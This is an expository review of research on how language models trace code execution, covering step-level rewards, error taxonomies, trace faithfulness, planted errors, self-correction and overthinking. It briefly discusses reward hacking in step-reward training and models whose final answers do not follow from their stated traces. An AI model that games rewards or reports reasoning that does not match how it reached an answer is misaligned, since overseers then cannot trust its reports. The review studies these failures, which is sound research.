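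StepCodeReasoner's improvement seems to depend partly on print statements. With them, it averaged 0.911 on CRUXEval's input and output tasks and 0.865 on LiveCodeBench. Without them, it averaged 0.848 and 0.770, slightly below CodeReasoner's 0.860 and 0.777. Wang and colleagues interpret the result without print statements as a sign that the model has internalised how programs run. That may be true, but these scores give no evidence that it has done so better than CodeReasoner, which was trained on final answers. The checkpoints also make responses longer, at about 470 tokens on CRUXEval compared with 310 for CodeReasoner.

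### A stricter reward from a second group

In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) independently tested step rewards with a model called CodeThinker. They object that *ExecVerify*, which rewards correct answers to separate questions about a run, can still reward an inconsistent chain of reasoning. CodeThinker instead divides each program into blocks and writes the values of all local variables after each block. A whole loop counts as one block, so this method also misses errors that cancel out before the loop ends.

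Two rules make the reward stricter than StepCodeReasoner's. A block earns credit only if every block before it is also correct, and the final answer earns credit only if every block is correct. A trace can earn up to 2 points for its blocks, with more weight for blocks that contain more branches, and up to 2 for its answer. If the example function had three blocks, with a weight of 3 for the loop and 1 for each of the others, a correct trace would earn 4 points. The trace that skips the subtraction fails at the loop, so it would earn 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 points for the first block and nothing for answering True.

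Qin and colleagues calculated the share of blocks that a model completes correctly before its first error. If a program has four blocks and the first error is in the third, the score is 50%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average score rose from 14.6% before training to 55.1% afterward. Much of this increase may come from learning the format, because the checker requires every local variable to match and the base model had never trained on the format. When asked to use the format, the base model still answered 62% of the questions correctly, which suggests that many of the errors in its steps were formatting errors.

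Even after training, the written steps were much less reliable than the answers. On CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench and REval, CodeThinker averaged 82.6% final accuracy, but on average only 55.1% of an answer's blocks came before the first error. Even if every wrong answer had failed at the first block, the right answers would have averaged about 67% (0.551 / 0.826). On average, at least 33% of a right answer's blocks therefore came at or after an error, although some of the later blocks may have been correct. Qin and colleagues claim at one point that their reward can "completely resolve" reward hacking. It removes the credit for a right answer after a detected error, but these figures show that the trained model still produces right answers after errors.

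Qin and colleagues also measured how much each part of the reward contributes to final accuracy. Without their special sampling method, which had added about one point, the model trained with both step and outcome rewards averaged 81.5%. Average final accuracy was 80.6% without the step rewards, 81.1% without the outcome reward, and 72.7% without any reinforcement learning. So a model trained only on final answers can be almost as accurate as one whose steps were also rewarded, which makes it hard to tell from final accuracy which training a model had.

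CodeThinker's written steps improved by 40 points on the group's own measure, but on REval's separate questions its state prediction rose only from 42.0% to 46.3%, and its path prediction fell from 47.2% to 44.5%. A model that learns to write correct values in a trained format may not get better at answering questions about the same kind of run. This also weakens the REval evidence about outcome reward, because a model's written steps could improve or get worse without a similar change in its REval scores.

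Scores from different groups are hard to compare. When Qin and colleagues retrained CodeReasoner, it reached 73.5% on CRUXEval output prediction, 12 points lower than Tang and colleagues had reported. In the same comparison, ExecVerify's method reached 71.9%, so outcome reward alone did slightly better than a method with step rewards. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, and in both StepCodeReasoner and CodeThinker, adding step rewards improved final accuracy.

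#### Larger models

Both groups also trained larger models. Qin and colleagues raised average final accuracy from 80.3% to 88.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 83.5% to 92.1% for one with 32 billion, which reached 95.2% on LiveCodeBench output prediction. Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.856 on REval, compared with 0.829 for their smaller one. Training with step rewards therefore continues to improve answers at larger sizes.

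These results don't show whether outcome reward leaves the same gap between answers and steps in larger models, because Wang and colleagues published step accuracy only for models with about 7 billion parameters. CodeReasoner's 14-billion-parameter version is the closest comparison, but its improved state score and unchanged path score come from separate questions. All of these models also write much shorter traces than the reasoning models most people use. A response of 310 tokens leaves little room to try an approach, reject it and start again, so the share of wrong steps measured here may not apply to traces of thousands of tokens.

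## Where released reasoning models go wrong when they trace code

An interpreter can't reliably check the long, free-form traces of the most widely used reasoning models, so Abdollahi and colleagues read such traces by hand. They tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and looked for the cause of each wrong prediction.

### Regular, edge and invalid inputs

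The 427 Python programs are reference solutions from two benchmarks for writing code. They cover all 164 problems in HumanEval+, averaging 8 lines of code, and 263 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, averaging 12 lines. Each program has 12 inputs. Five are regular inputs from the benchmark's tests, five are edge cases, such as an empty string or 100 opening brackets in a row, and two are invalid, for example because an argument is missing. The model has to identify the invalid inputs.

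Each model made 5,124 predictions. The table combines the two benchmarks and gives the share of predictions that were wrong.

| Model | Regular inputs | Edge inputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 2.3% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model it tested. The description of the study names o4-mini, but several results tables name GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace before answering. The study was meant to test only reasoning models, and the OpenAI model did best on regular inputs, so o4-mini seems more likely.

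Three of the researchers independently labelled each wrong prediction with the first statement where the trace departed from the real execution and the overall cause of the failure. For example, a model that skips the subtraction in the example function answers True on [4, 3] instead of False. The first wrong statement would be `total -= 1`, and the cause would be a skipped statement. Three other researchers reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often the first three agreed.

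On regular and edge inputs, 746 of the 1,424 wrong predictions (52%) first went wrong at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update. Loops and conditions accounted for fewer. A model can therefore follow the structure of a program and still get a simple line wrong. Assignments may not be harder to follow than branches, though, because most programs contain more of them and the paper gives no error rate per executed statement.

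### The nine types of error

Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the causes into nine types. The counts below sum the results for the four models on regular and edge inputs.

| Type of error | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8. |
| Indexing | 127 | Claude gave eleven values to `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which is empty. |
| Misreported output | 116 | Gemini built the correct string "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". |
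| Skipped statements | 113 | Gemini left out updates to a value inside a loop. |
| Unverified facts or logic | 99 | Claude accepted 2,639 as a prime factor, although it equals 7 × 13 × 29. |
| Misread input | 97 | Models misread a string or its length. |
| Control flow | 89 | Gemini recorded the condition `s[9] == s[8]` as true when it was false. |
| Library functions | 55 | Claude gave the wrong result for an MD5 hash. |
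| Hallucination | 34 | Gemini reported a time-limit error for a program that runs to the end. |

Computation errors make up 48% of the 1,400 labelled failures. They include mistakes in arithmetic, counting, converting numbers and combining bits. In one case, Gemini counted a list of 50 "a"s and 50 "b"s as 48 + 48 = 96 elements. In another, it evaluated minus infinity plus infinity as 0, where Python gives "not a number". One early mistake can also make many later values wrong, as happened when later terms of the same sequence depended on the 9.

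The range example shows a different kind of mistake. The third argument, −1, makes the range count down from −11, but the stopping value, 0, is higher than −11, so Python never runs the loop. Claude counted up from −11 to −1 instead and traced the loop as if it had run.

Control flow errors rank seventh in Abdollahi and colleagues' counts, although they state that these are the second most common type. The order of the smaller types isn't very meaningful anyway, because their boundaries are unclear. In one program, Gemini treated `s[13]` and `s[14]` as the same character, which counts as an indexing error. Its almost identical mistake with `s[9]` and `s[8]` counts as a control flow error. The MD5 case could also be a computation error, since working out a hash by hand takes dozens of steps of bit arithmetic. Computation errors are more than five times as common as any other type, so they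 would still be the most common if a few doubtful labels changed.

The programs that caused failures also had simpler structures. Their cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, averaged 2.78, compared with 4.10 for the others. This fits the finding that models often fail at calculations, since a program with few branches can still require a lot of arithmetic. These failures happened without any attempt to mislead the models, and misleading comments in the code cause further errors.

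#### Supplying the correct calculation

If calculation is the main weakness, a tool that calculates correctly should help. In a test on 439 computation errors, this kind of help fixed 258, or 58.8%. For each error, a person located the mistake, wrote a short Python expression for the intended calculation and ran it. The model then received the correct part of its trace and the correct result, and tried again.

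The test measures how well models use a correct value after someone else has found the mistake. A model working alone would also have to notice which calculation needs a tool. The researchers also didn't have the models continue from the same point without the result, so some errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The 181 errors that remained are harder to attribute to weak arithmetic. Some models failed to work the supplied value into their reasoning, and others used it but then made a new mistake.

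### Right steps followed by a wrong output

In 116 of the failures, the model followed the program correctly and then reported the wrong result, as when a model writes 4, 3, 5 and then answers False. This is the reverse of a flawed positive, so output accuracy can understate or overstate how well a model traces code. These failures were most common on HumanEval+ edge inputs, which produced 49 of the 116. Long inputs often produce long outputs, which may give a model more chances to make a copying error.

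Misreported outputs are only 8% of the failures and about 0.7% of all predictions on regular and edge inputs. The annotators would have missed a related problem, where the trace leads to a wrong output but the model gives the right one. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mismatch together in *Breaking the Chain*. They asked 12 models to write an execution trace for CRUXEval functions and then state the output, and compared the stated output with the one the trace implies.

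The most consistent model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time. Smaller models' answers often matched less than 50% of the time. Some mismatches may be formatting problems, because the researchers extracted the traces and answers by simple pattern matching. They also turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, so these figures don't measure how often a reasoning model contradicts itself.

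The researchers then edited the traces and asked for the output again. They corrected the wrong traces, and in the correct ones they changed the value of a variable so that the trace implied a different output. Qwen3-235B's new answer matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The model may have worked out the output from the program again and ignored the trace.

Somov and colleagues found that most models accepted corrections less readily than planted errors, including on CRUXEval. We would expect the reverse if models ignored planted errors because they were relying on the program in the prompt, which would be defensible. The comparison isn't quite even, because the corrections involved programs that the model had already got wrong and that were probably harder. Still, the low rate at which models accepted corrections is good evidence that their answers often don't depend on the trace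 above them.

### Right answers that nobody read

Abdollahi and colleagues annotated only failed predictions, so their study doesn't show how often the models reached a right answer after a wrong step. The four models made 15,656 correct predictions on regular and edge inputs. If only 9% of these followed a wrong step, that would add about as many faulty traces as the annotators labelled. Among the trained 7-billion-parameter models, the share of right answers with a wrong checkpoint was probably higher than 9%.

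Reading only failures also affects which errors appear common. The count includes an error only if it changes the output, so the 48% is the share of failures caused by computation errors, which may differ from their share of all wrong steps.

### Predicting which lines run, and changing them

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, used most of the same error types to classify mistakes on two different tasks. In the forward task, the model lists every line a program runs on a given input. In the backward task, the model changes the input so that the program enters a branch it did not enter before. The example function never reaches `total -= 1` on [4, 2], so a correct forward answer would leave that line out, and a correct backward answer could be [4, 3].

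The 445 programs come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, and the PythonSaga programs have deeper nesting and more recursion. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the 13 models at the forward task, giving exactly the right lines for 91.9% of the CRUXEval programs but only 59.6% of the PythonSaga programs. On the backward task, it succeeded on 94.3% of the CRUXEval programs and 91.5% of the PythonSaga programs. So on PythonSaga, it could often redirect a program even when it couldn't list the lines that had run originally. The scoring probably explains part of this difference, because a forward answer must match the whole list, while many inputs can reach a given branch.

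The researchers read the failed traces of four closed models and sorted the errors into ten types. The table adds up their counts. A failure can have more than one label.

| Type of error | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 217 | 0 |
| Empty or incomplete response | 132 | 120 |
| Misread task | 72 | 26 |
| Skipped statements | 37 | 0 |
| Computation | 7 | 6 |
| Unverified facts or logic | 7 | 10 |
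| Misreported output | 5 | 0 |
| Control flow | 4 | 8 |
| Library functions | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong output format | 0 | 73 |

Seven of the ten names also appear in Abdollahi and colleagues' list. The new list leaves out indexing and misread input, and adds misread tasks, empty responses and wrong formats. Computation errors fall from 48% of the failures to about 1% of the forward labels, mostly because the tasks differ. To list the lines that run, a model only has to work out whether each condition is true, and a wrong sum often doesn't change that. On [4, 3, 2], skipping the subtraction would change the total but not which branch each number takes.

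Hasanov and colleagues also use "hallucination" differently from Abdollahi and colleagues, who apply it to invented values and invented runtime errors. In Hasanov and colleagues' labels, it means that the model listed a line that isn't executable, such as the `else:` line in the example function, which Python coverage tools normally don't count. A model could include that line by mistake and still understand which branch ran. Hallucinations, empty responses and misread tasks make up 421 of the 483 forward labels, so most of these failures are weak evidence of whether the model followed the program.

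In one backward failure, Claude had to choose a letter that appears an even number of times in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr". It listed "a", "b", "e", "u" and "r" as suitable and chose "b", which it counted four times instead of three. If it had chosen "a", "u" or "r", its answer would have been correct even though it had miscounted "b" and "e". The researchers read only failures, so they would not have examined the trace.

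In the other, Claude needed text containing an empty line. It chose the letter "A" followed by one line break and wrote that Python's `splitlines()` would return "A" and an empty string, but it returns only "A". Claude had also considered adding a second line break, which would have worked. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a similar mistake by the same model with the function `split()`.

### Later models and longer runs

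Newer models are much better at tracing short programs, but they still make errors on long runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to contest problems. No model could run code. Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for an input with a short run and one for an input with a longer run. The other two are about the values of selected variables in the longer run, one during a loop and one after it.

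The table gives the share of correct answers with each model's high reasoning setting.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score over all four questions fell from 74.8% to 25.2%. *The Path Not Taken* had found no consistent benefit from reasoning when it compared separate reasoning and ordinary models. On the forward task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on CRUXEval but higher on HumanEval. Chen, Bucur and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering, because they changed the reasoning setting within the same model.

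GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right final output on the long run in 77.0% of cases but the right values after the loop in only 63.5%. So in at least 13.5% of cases, it got the final output right but the earlier values wrong. This resembles a flawed positive, but the two answers came from separate sessions, and the questions about values may be harder because they require several numbers in a fixed format. A model also doesn't always need those values to find the output. For example, one program goes through a string of 1,002 characters, and a model might find the pattern and use a formula to calculate the result. That reasoning could be valid even if the model never tracked the variables.

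The study's grading doesn't distinguish arithmetic mistakes from copying or formatting mistakes, so it can't be used to update Abdollahi and colleagues' error counts. A small side experiment gives some indication of the kinds of mistakes involved. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, such as a formula linking one step to the next. The model's correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it had to give only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also had to explain itself. Some of the explanations stated the rule correctly but then contained mistakes in arithmetic, tracking values, reading the input or copying. The researchers didn't count these errors, which are familiar from the 2025 study.

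Writing out every step exactly is harder still. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) tested models on complete execution traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 5.6% exactly right. A single wrong line makes the whole trace count as wrong. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how often those models make the same errors.

### What hidden reasoning leaves outsiders to check

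Outsiders can't read the full reasoning of most leading models. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, but users can see how many tokens the model used and request a summary. Google also provides summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and most newer Claude models leave out the summary unless the user asks for it.

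The 2025 study by Abdollahi and colleagues already had this problem. They prompted each model to write out how it reached the output, with attention to branches and changing values. Claude 4 models returned a summary of their reasoning at the time, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*. For Claude, Gemini and o4-mini, the annotators must therefore have read an explanation or a summary, which may differ from the hidden reasoning. A "skipped statement" might be a step that the model worked through but left out of the visible text. An explanation might also contain a copying error that was not in the hidden reasoning.

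DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of these models whose whole trace anyone can read, because its developer released the model openly. Computation errors made up 224 of its 418 labelled failures (54%), so the main finding doesn't depend on the models with hidden reasoning.

Outsiders can check a closed model's final output against an interpreter. They can also ask for the values of particular variables and check those, as Wang and colleagues did with much smaller models. But the model may produce these values after it has finished reasoning, so correct values don't prove that the hidden steps were correct. A correct summary of the reasoning doesn't prove this either, and an error in a summary may come from the model that wrote the summary. Outsiders also can't test faithfulness by editing a hidden step.

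Asking for more visible reasoning may not help. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, so a researcher who repeated the 2025 study's prompt on them might get a refusal instead of a trace. A stronger test is possible with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the model's chain of thought in a separate field. Researchers could annotate the reasoning behind its right answers as well as its wrong ones and count the flawed positives directly.

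## Rechecking inside the trace: self-correction and overthinking

Counting flawed positives in free-form traces requires a rule for grading steps that the model later withdraws. The rule can grade every value the model writes or only the last value it states for each step.

The table applies both rules to five traces of the example function on [4, 3, 2], where the correct totals are 4, 3 and 5. All five traces end with the correct answer, True.

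| Values written | Every value counts | Only the last stated values count |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, then a correction to 3, 5 | 3 of 5 right, invalid | 3 of 3 right, valid |
| 4, 3, 5, then a mistaken "correction" to 4, 6 | 3 of 5 right, invalid | 1 of 3 right, invalid |
| 4, 4, 6, then a correction of the second value only | 2 of 4 right, invalid | 2 of 3 right, invalid |
| 4, 3, 5, then 4, 3, 5 again | 6 of 6 right, valid | 3 of 3 right, valid |
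| 4, 4, 6, then 4, 4, 6 again | 2 of 6 right, invalid | 1 of 3 right, invalid |

Counting every value gives a successful correction and a harmful one the same score. It also makes step accuracy depend on how much the model repeats itself. If the model in the top row wrote out 4, 3, 5 twice more, its score would rise from 60% to 82% without the model understanding the program any better. Counting only the last values avoids both problems, but it hides the original mistakes, so it can't be used to measure how often the model makes them.

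An interpreter can't settle this, because someone first has to decide which earlier value each correction replaces. The fixed formats of StepCodeReasoner and CodeThinker largely avoid this problem by giving each value its own place in the response. Abdollahi and colleagues, who read free-form traces, recorded the statement where each failed trace first departed from the program. Applied literally, this rule would count a slip the model had already repaired as the cause of the failure, even if a later mistake caused the wrong output. They also read only failed traces, so their counts leave out every repair that led to a correct output.

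### How often rechecking changes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted reflections in detail for mathematics, using 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of problems. Another language model found every line that stated a possible final answer, and the text between one such answer and the next counted as a reflection. People who checked 426 of the extracted answers agreed with 94% of them.

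More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Most models corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 2% of their reflections. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Corrections are rare partly because many first answers are already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and rechecking raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, then rechecking repairs a net 15% of the wrong first answers. That sounds much better than saying that 2% of reflections correct an answer. The models also misdirected their effort, reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones.

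The study counts corrections only after the model has stated a possible answer. In the example function, a model might write 4, 4, change the second value to 3, and only then reach True. The study would miss that correction. Its figures therefore measure how often models revise answers. Models may correct intermediate steps much more often, and those corrections matter more for tracing a program.

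Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces that contain rechecking. They cut correct responses at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version with the same total amount of text. Training on traces with six answers raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that repeated attempts show a model more ways of solving the same problem. But they had selected responses that stated the right answer more than six times, so the training data probably contained few examples of a model abandoning a wrong one.

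### Errors planted in a trace

A model's own mistakes are hard to interpret because a difficult question can cause both an early error and a wrong final answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first reasoning step points to a wrong answer, its final answer is usually wrong too. This may mean that models rarely recover from early errors, or only that the questions were too hard for them. Researchers can separate these explanations by planting an error in the reasoning for a question the model can already solve.

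*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this with questions that a model has answered correctly in several steps. The researchers change one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue. Suppose the example function returned `total` itself, and we changed the second value on [4, 3, 2] from 3 to 8. The study distinguishes three outcomes, which would look like this:

- **Self-correction:** the model points out that 4 − 1 is 3, then writes 5.
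- **Silent bypass:** the model writes 5 without mentioning the 8.
- **Error propagation:** the model adds 2 to 8 and answers 10.

Self-correction and silent bypass both produce the right answer, but only self-correction repairs the trace. After a silent bypass, the last stated values are 4, 8, 5, so the trace is invalid under either rule. A recovery rate based on final answers therefore overstates how often a model fixes its written reasoning. In the study, continuations with wrong answers also reused more of the planted text than those with silent bypasses, which is evidence that the planted error caused the wrong answers.

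Two other studies planted errors in mathematics solutions. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a larger model then inserts a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or swapping an operator. The original model continues as if it had written the mistake itself. Its score is its accuracy after the mistake divided by its normal accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% would score 75%. According to the paper, models can correct themselves in this setting, but a score based on final answers doesn't show whether a model explicitly corrected the mistake or reached the right answer without mentioning it.

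*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead inserts the same mistakes into every model's reasoning. GPT-5 wrote one arithmetic error for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Using the same mistakes makes models easier to compare, but a model may detect an inserted mistake more easily than one of its own.

The closest test for code execution is Somov and colleagues' experiment with edited CRUXEval traces. Qwen3-235B rarely gave the output that an edited trace implied. It seemed to resist edits that introduced errors, but it also often ignored corrections. The test compared only outputs, so it doesn't show that the model found the planted mistakes.

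### Altered final digits

Models sometimes accept a wrong final number even when the working before it is correct. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning for a long multiplication, changed one digit of the result and put the altered text in a new prompt as the model's "previous thought". The altered text gave 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 as 159,973,389,714,262 instead of 159,973,388,714,262.

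DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the last addition with correct numbers:

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

The sum is the correct product, but the model wrote the altered one. Its only error in the published excerpt was in the final step, at the digit the researchers had changed.

They scored each answer as

r = D / (2D − C)

where D is the number of digits they altered and C is the number of altered digits that the model copied. If the model copies none of them, r is 0.5, and if it copies all of them, r is 1. The table shows average scores when the prompt gave no warning about possible errors. The arithmetic scores average over tests with one to six altered digits, and the word problems had one altered digit.

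| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Doubao | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kimi k1.5 | not reported | not reported | 1.00 |

If every answer was either fully right or fully misled, a score of 0.83 means that two in three answers were misled. The samples are tiny, though. Most of the arithmetic scores are consistent with six answers, and there were six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer on three of the word problems.

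Telling the model in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 0.83 on addition after this warning. Starting the model's own reply with a statement that its earlier thinking was incorrect worked better. This brought all three models that Cui and colleagues could test this way down to 0.5, except that DeepSeek-R1 got worse at multiplication.

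The models also did less work when they had an answer to copy. On the word problems it completed, DeepSeek-R1 took 74 to 150 seconds without the altered text and 14 to 18 seconds with it. The models generally caught larger alterations more easily, perhaps because the result then differed more obviously from their own calculation. Removing the self-reflection passage from the altered text also helped, lowering the average score on addition from 0.875 to 0.5. That passage may have made the wrong result look already checked.

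These results are evidence that a model can recheck a number and accept it even though the model's own working contradicts it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the altered text was in the prompt, and a model may have learned to treat text in the prompt as correct. The models also all date from early 2025 or before.

### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1's unaltered reasoning traces. They found that the traces usually restate the problem, work through it to a first answer, and then reconsider that answer one or more times before the model commits to a final one. They call it rumination when the model keeps returning to a point it has already examined.

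In one example, the model has to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. It correctly answers 3, then checks several times whether "half that much" could refer to something else, returning to 3 each time. All of this text is valid under either grading rule, but the repeated checks add nothing to the answer.

Rechecking can also introduce errors. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It soon finds the correct answer, 720, by treating the three as a block. It then tries fixing one of the three in place and gets 240, because it counts only the arrangements where that person sits in the middle of the group. It returns to this calculation repeatedly, and by the twentieth cycle it has a third answer, 480. If we graded only the last values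 in this part of the trace, we would mark the problem wrong even though the model had already solved it.

The researchers measured rumination by the share of five-word sequences that a trace repeats. Traces were more repetitive on harder mathematics problems, and there was some evidence that they were also more repetitive when the answer was wrong.

#### Too much reasoning on the same problem

Overthinking means continuing to reason after further text has stopped improving the answer or has begun to make it worse. To test for it, Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and divided each problem's responses into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy first rose with length and then fell, and average accuracy across all 30 followed the same pattern.

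Multiplication gave a similar result. DeepSeek-R1 was always right when both numbers had up to six digits and almost always wrong above twelve, whatever the length of its trace. For numbers of seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose as traces got longer, peaked, and then fell considerably for the longest traces.

Comparing responses to the same AIME problem rules out the simplest explanation, that harder problems produce longer traces, but it doesn't prove that the extra text caused the wrong answers. The researchers suggest two possible causes. A model may start with an unworkable approach and keep trying until it gives up, so the mistake makes the trace longer. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another, as nearly happens in the seating problem. Stopping earlier would have preserved the right answer only in the second case.

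### Length and simulation in code execution

In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signs in output prediction on CRUXEval, where DeepSeek-R1 was right 94.1% of the time and QwQ-32B 82.6%. They split each trace into segments, had a language model label what each segment does, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer was right.

Longer traces with more segments were more likely to end in a wrong output, as were traces with more "mental execution" (step-by-step simulation of the program). Traces with a higher proportion of statements about the code itself were more likely to be right. Fang and colleagues conclude that analysis of the code, "rather than exhaustive simulation, drives correctness", and they describe the simulation as a sign of overthinking.

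The correlation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A program with a long loop needs more simulation and also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model has to update the total three times for [4, 3, 2] but 50 times for a list of 50 numbers, and the longer trace would be more error-prone even if every step were necessary. A direct test also suggests the opposite, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on real programs when Chen, Bucur and colleagues reduced its reasoning to the minimum.

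The classifier was also less useful than its accuracy suggests. It judged 88% of DeepSeek-R1's traces correctly, but always guessing "correct" would have scored about 94%. A version trained on a mixture of easier and harder programs reached 94% for DeepSeek-R1 but identified none of the wrong outputs. The original classifier did better with QwQ-32B, scoring 89% compared with about 83% for always guessing "correct".

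The researchers then adjusted the prompt and had the models retry some wrong traces that looked unusual. DeepSeek-R1 got 16 of 20 right on the second attempt, and QwQ-32B got 42 of 65. But the researchers already knew these outputs were wrong, and the figures don't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of trying again. When they chained two functions, so that one's output became the other's input, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only 11 of 51.

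In extreme cases, a trace can become repetitive and never recover, which is called reasoning collapse. In one published trace, the model repeats "perhaps the code is correct and the error is not there" until the trace ends. Misleading hints in a program can also cause such loops.

### Coherent and incoherent coding traces

*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,376 traces from four coding tasks: writing code, predicting a program's output, debugging, and translating code between languages. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and a distilled model with 8 billion parameters trained on its traces.

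Three language models each judged three times whether a trace was valid, meaning that it was internally consistent and moved coherently toward the solution. The researchers combined the nine verdicts, weighting each by the judge's stated confidence. Two people decided the cases where the combined confidence was 0.8 or lower.

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Distilled 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces judged invalid | 251 of 1,690 (15%) | 673 of 1,686 (40%) |
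| Reasoning tokens in valid traces | 3,690 | 4,330 |
| Reasoning tokens in invalid traces | 6,609 | 6,991 |

The mix of tasks could explain part of the difference in length, because traces for writing code are much longer than the others. But the difference is also large within code writing, where DeepSeek-R1-0528's valid traces had 7,102 tokens and its invalid ones had 17,163.

Yin and colleagues also labelled each part of a trace by what it does, such as designing a solution, recalling knowledge or verifying a result. Valid traces tended to return to verification after each change of plan. When the distilled model wrote code, 46.6% of its valid traces went from verification to planning and back to verification, compared with 19.6% of its invalid ones. Invalid traces more often returned to the design without testing it. 56.4% of the invalid traces looped between design and recalled knowledge,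 compared with 15.9% of the valid ones. The number of rechecks therefore seems to matter less than whether each one tests something specific.

#### Results for predicting outputs

The typical pattern for output prediction was to read the program and then alternate between checking values and commenting on progress. After a comment, valid traces from both models more often returned to checking. Invalid traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 more often went back to reinterpreting the problem, and those from the distilled model more often went back to designing an approach.

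For example, a model tracing [4, 3, 2] might flag its second value as possibly wrong and test it by recalculating 4 − 1. Or it might restate what the function is supposed to do without checking the value.

The distilled model's traces for this task were 133% longer than DeepSeek-R1-0528's, but its accuracy was lower (44.2% versus 55.8%). The study doesn't report separate lengths for valid and invalid output-prediction traces, so we can't tell whether the difference in the table holds for this task.

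#### What the judges measured

The judges had no interpreter, and the standard they applied is close to what Samineni and colleagues call coherence. Averaged over the four tasks, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved about 70% of the problems, but the judges accepted 85% of its traces. If accuracy was similar in the judged traces, at least 15% of all its traces were judged valid despite ending in a wrong answer. For the distilled model, the minimum is about 9%. None of these wrong-answer traces would be valid under the stricter definition, which requires every checkable step and the conclusion to be right.

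The judges could also count an unnecessary detour as a fault. Longer traces have more room for detours, so this definition may partly explain the link between length and invalidity. Problem difficulty may also contribute, since hard problems can cause both long traces and mistakes. Unlike the AIME experiment, this study doesn't compare traces of different lengths for the same problem.

One of its own experiments suggests that longer reasoning can help. The researchers added prompt instructions that encouraged the patterns of valid traces and discouraged those of invalid ones. The table, which includes two newer models, shows the effect on output prediction, averaged over three runs.

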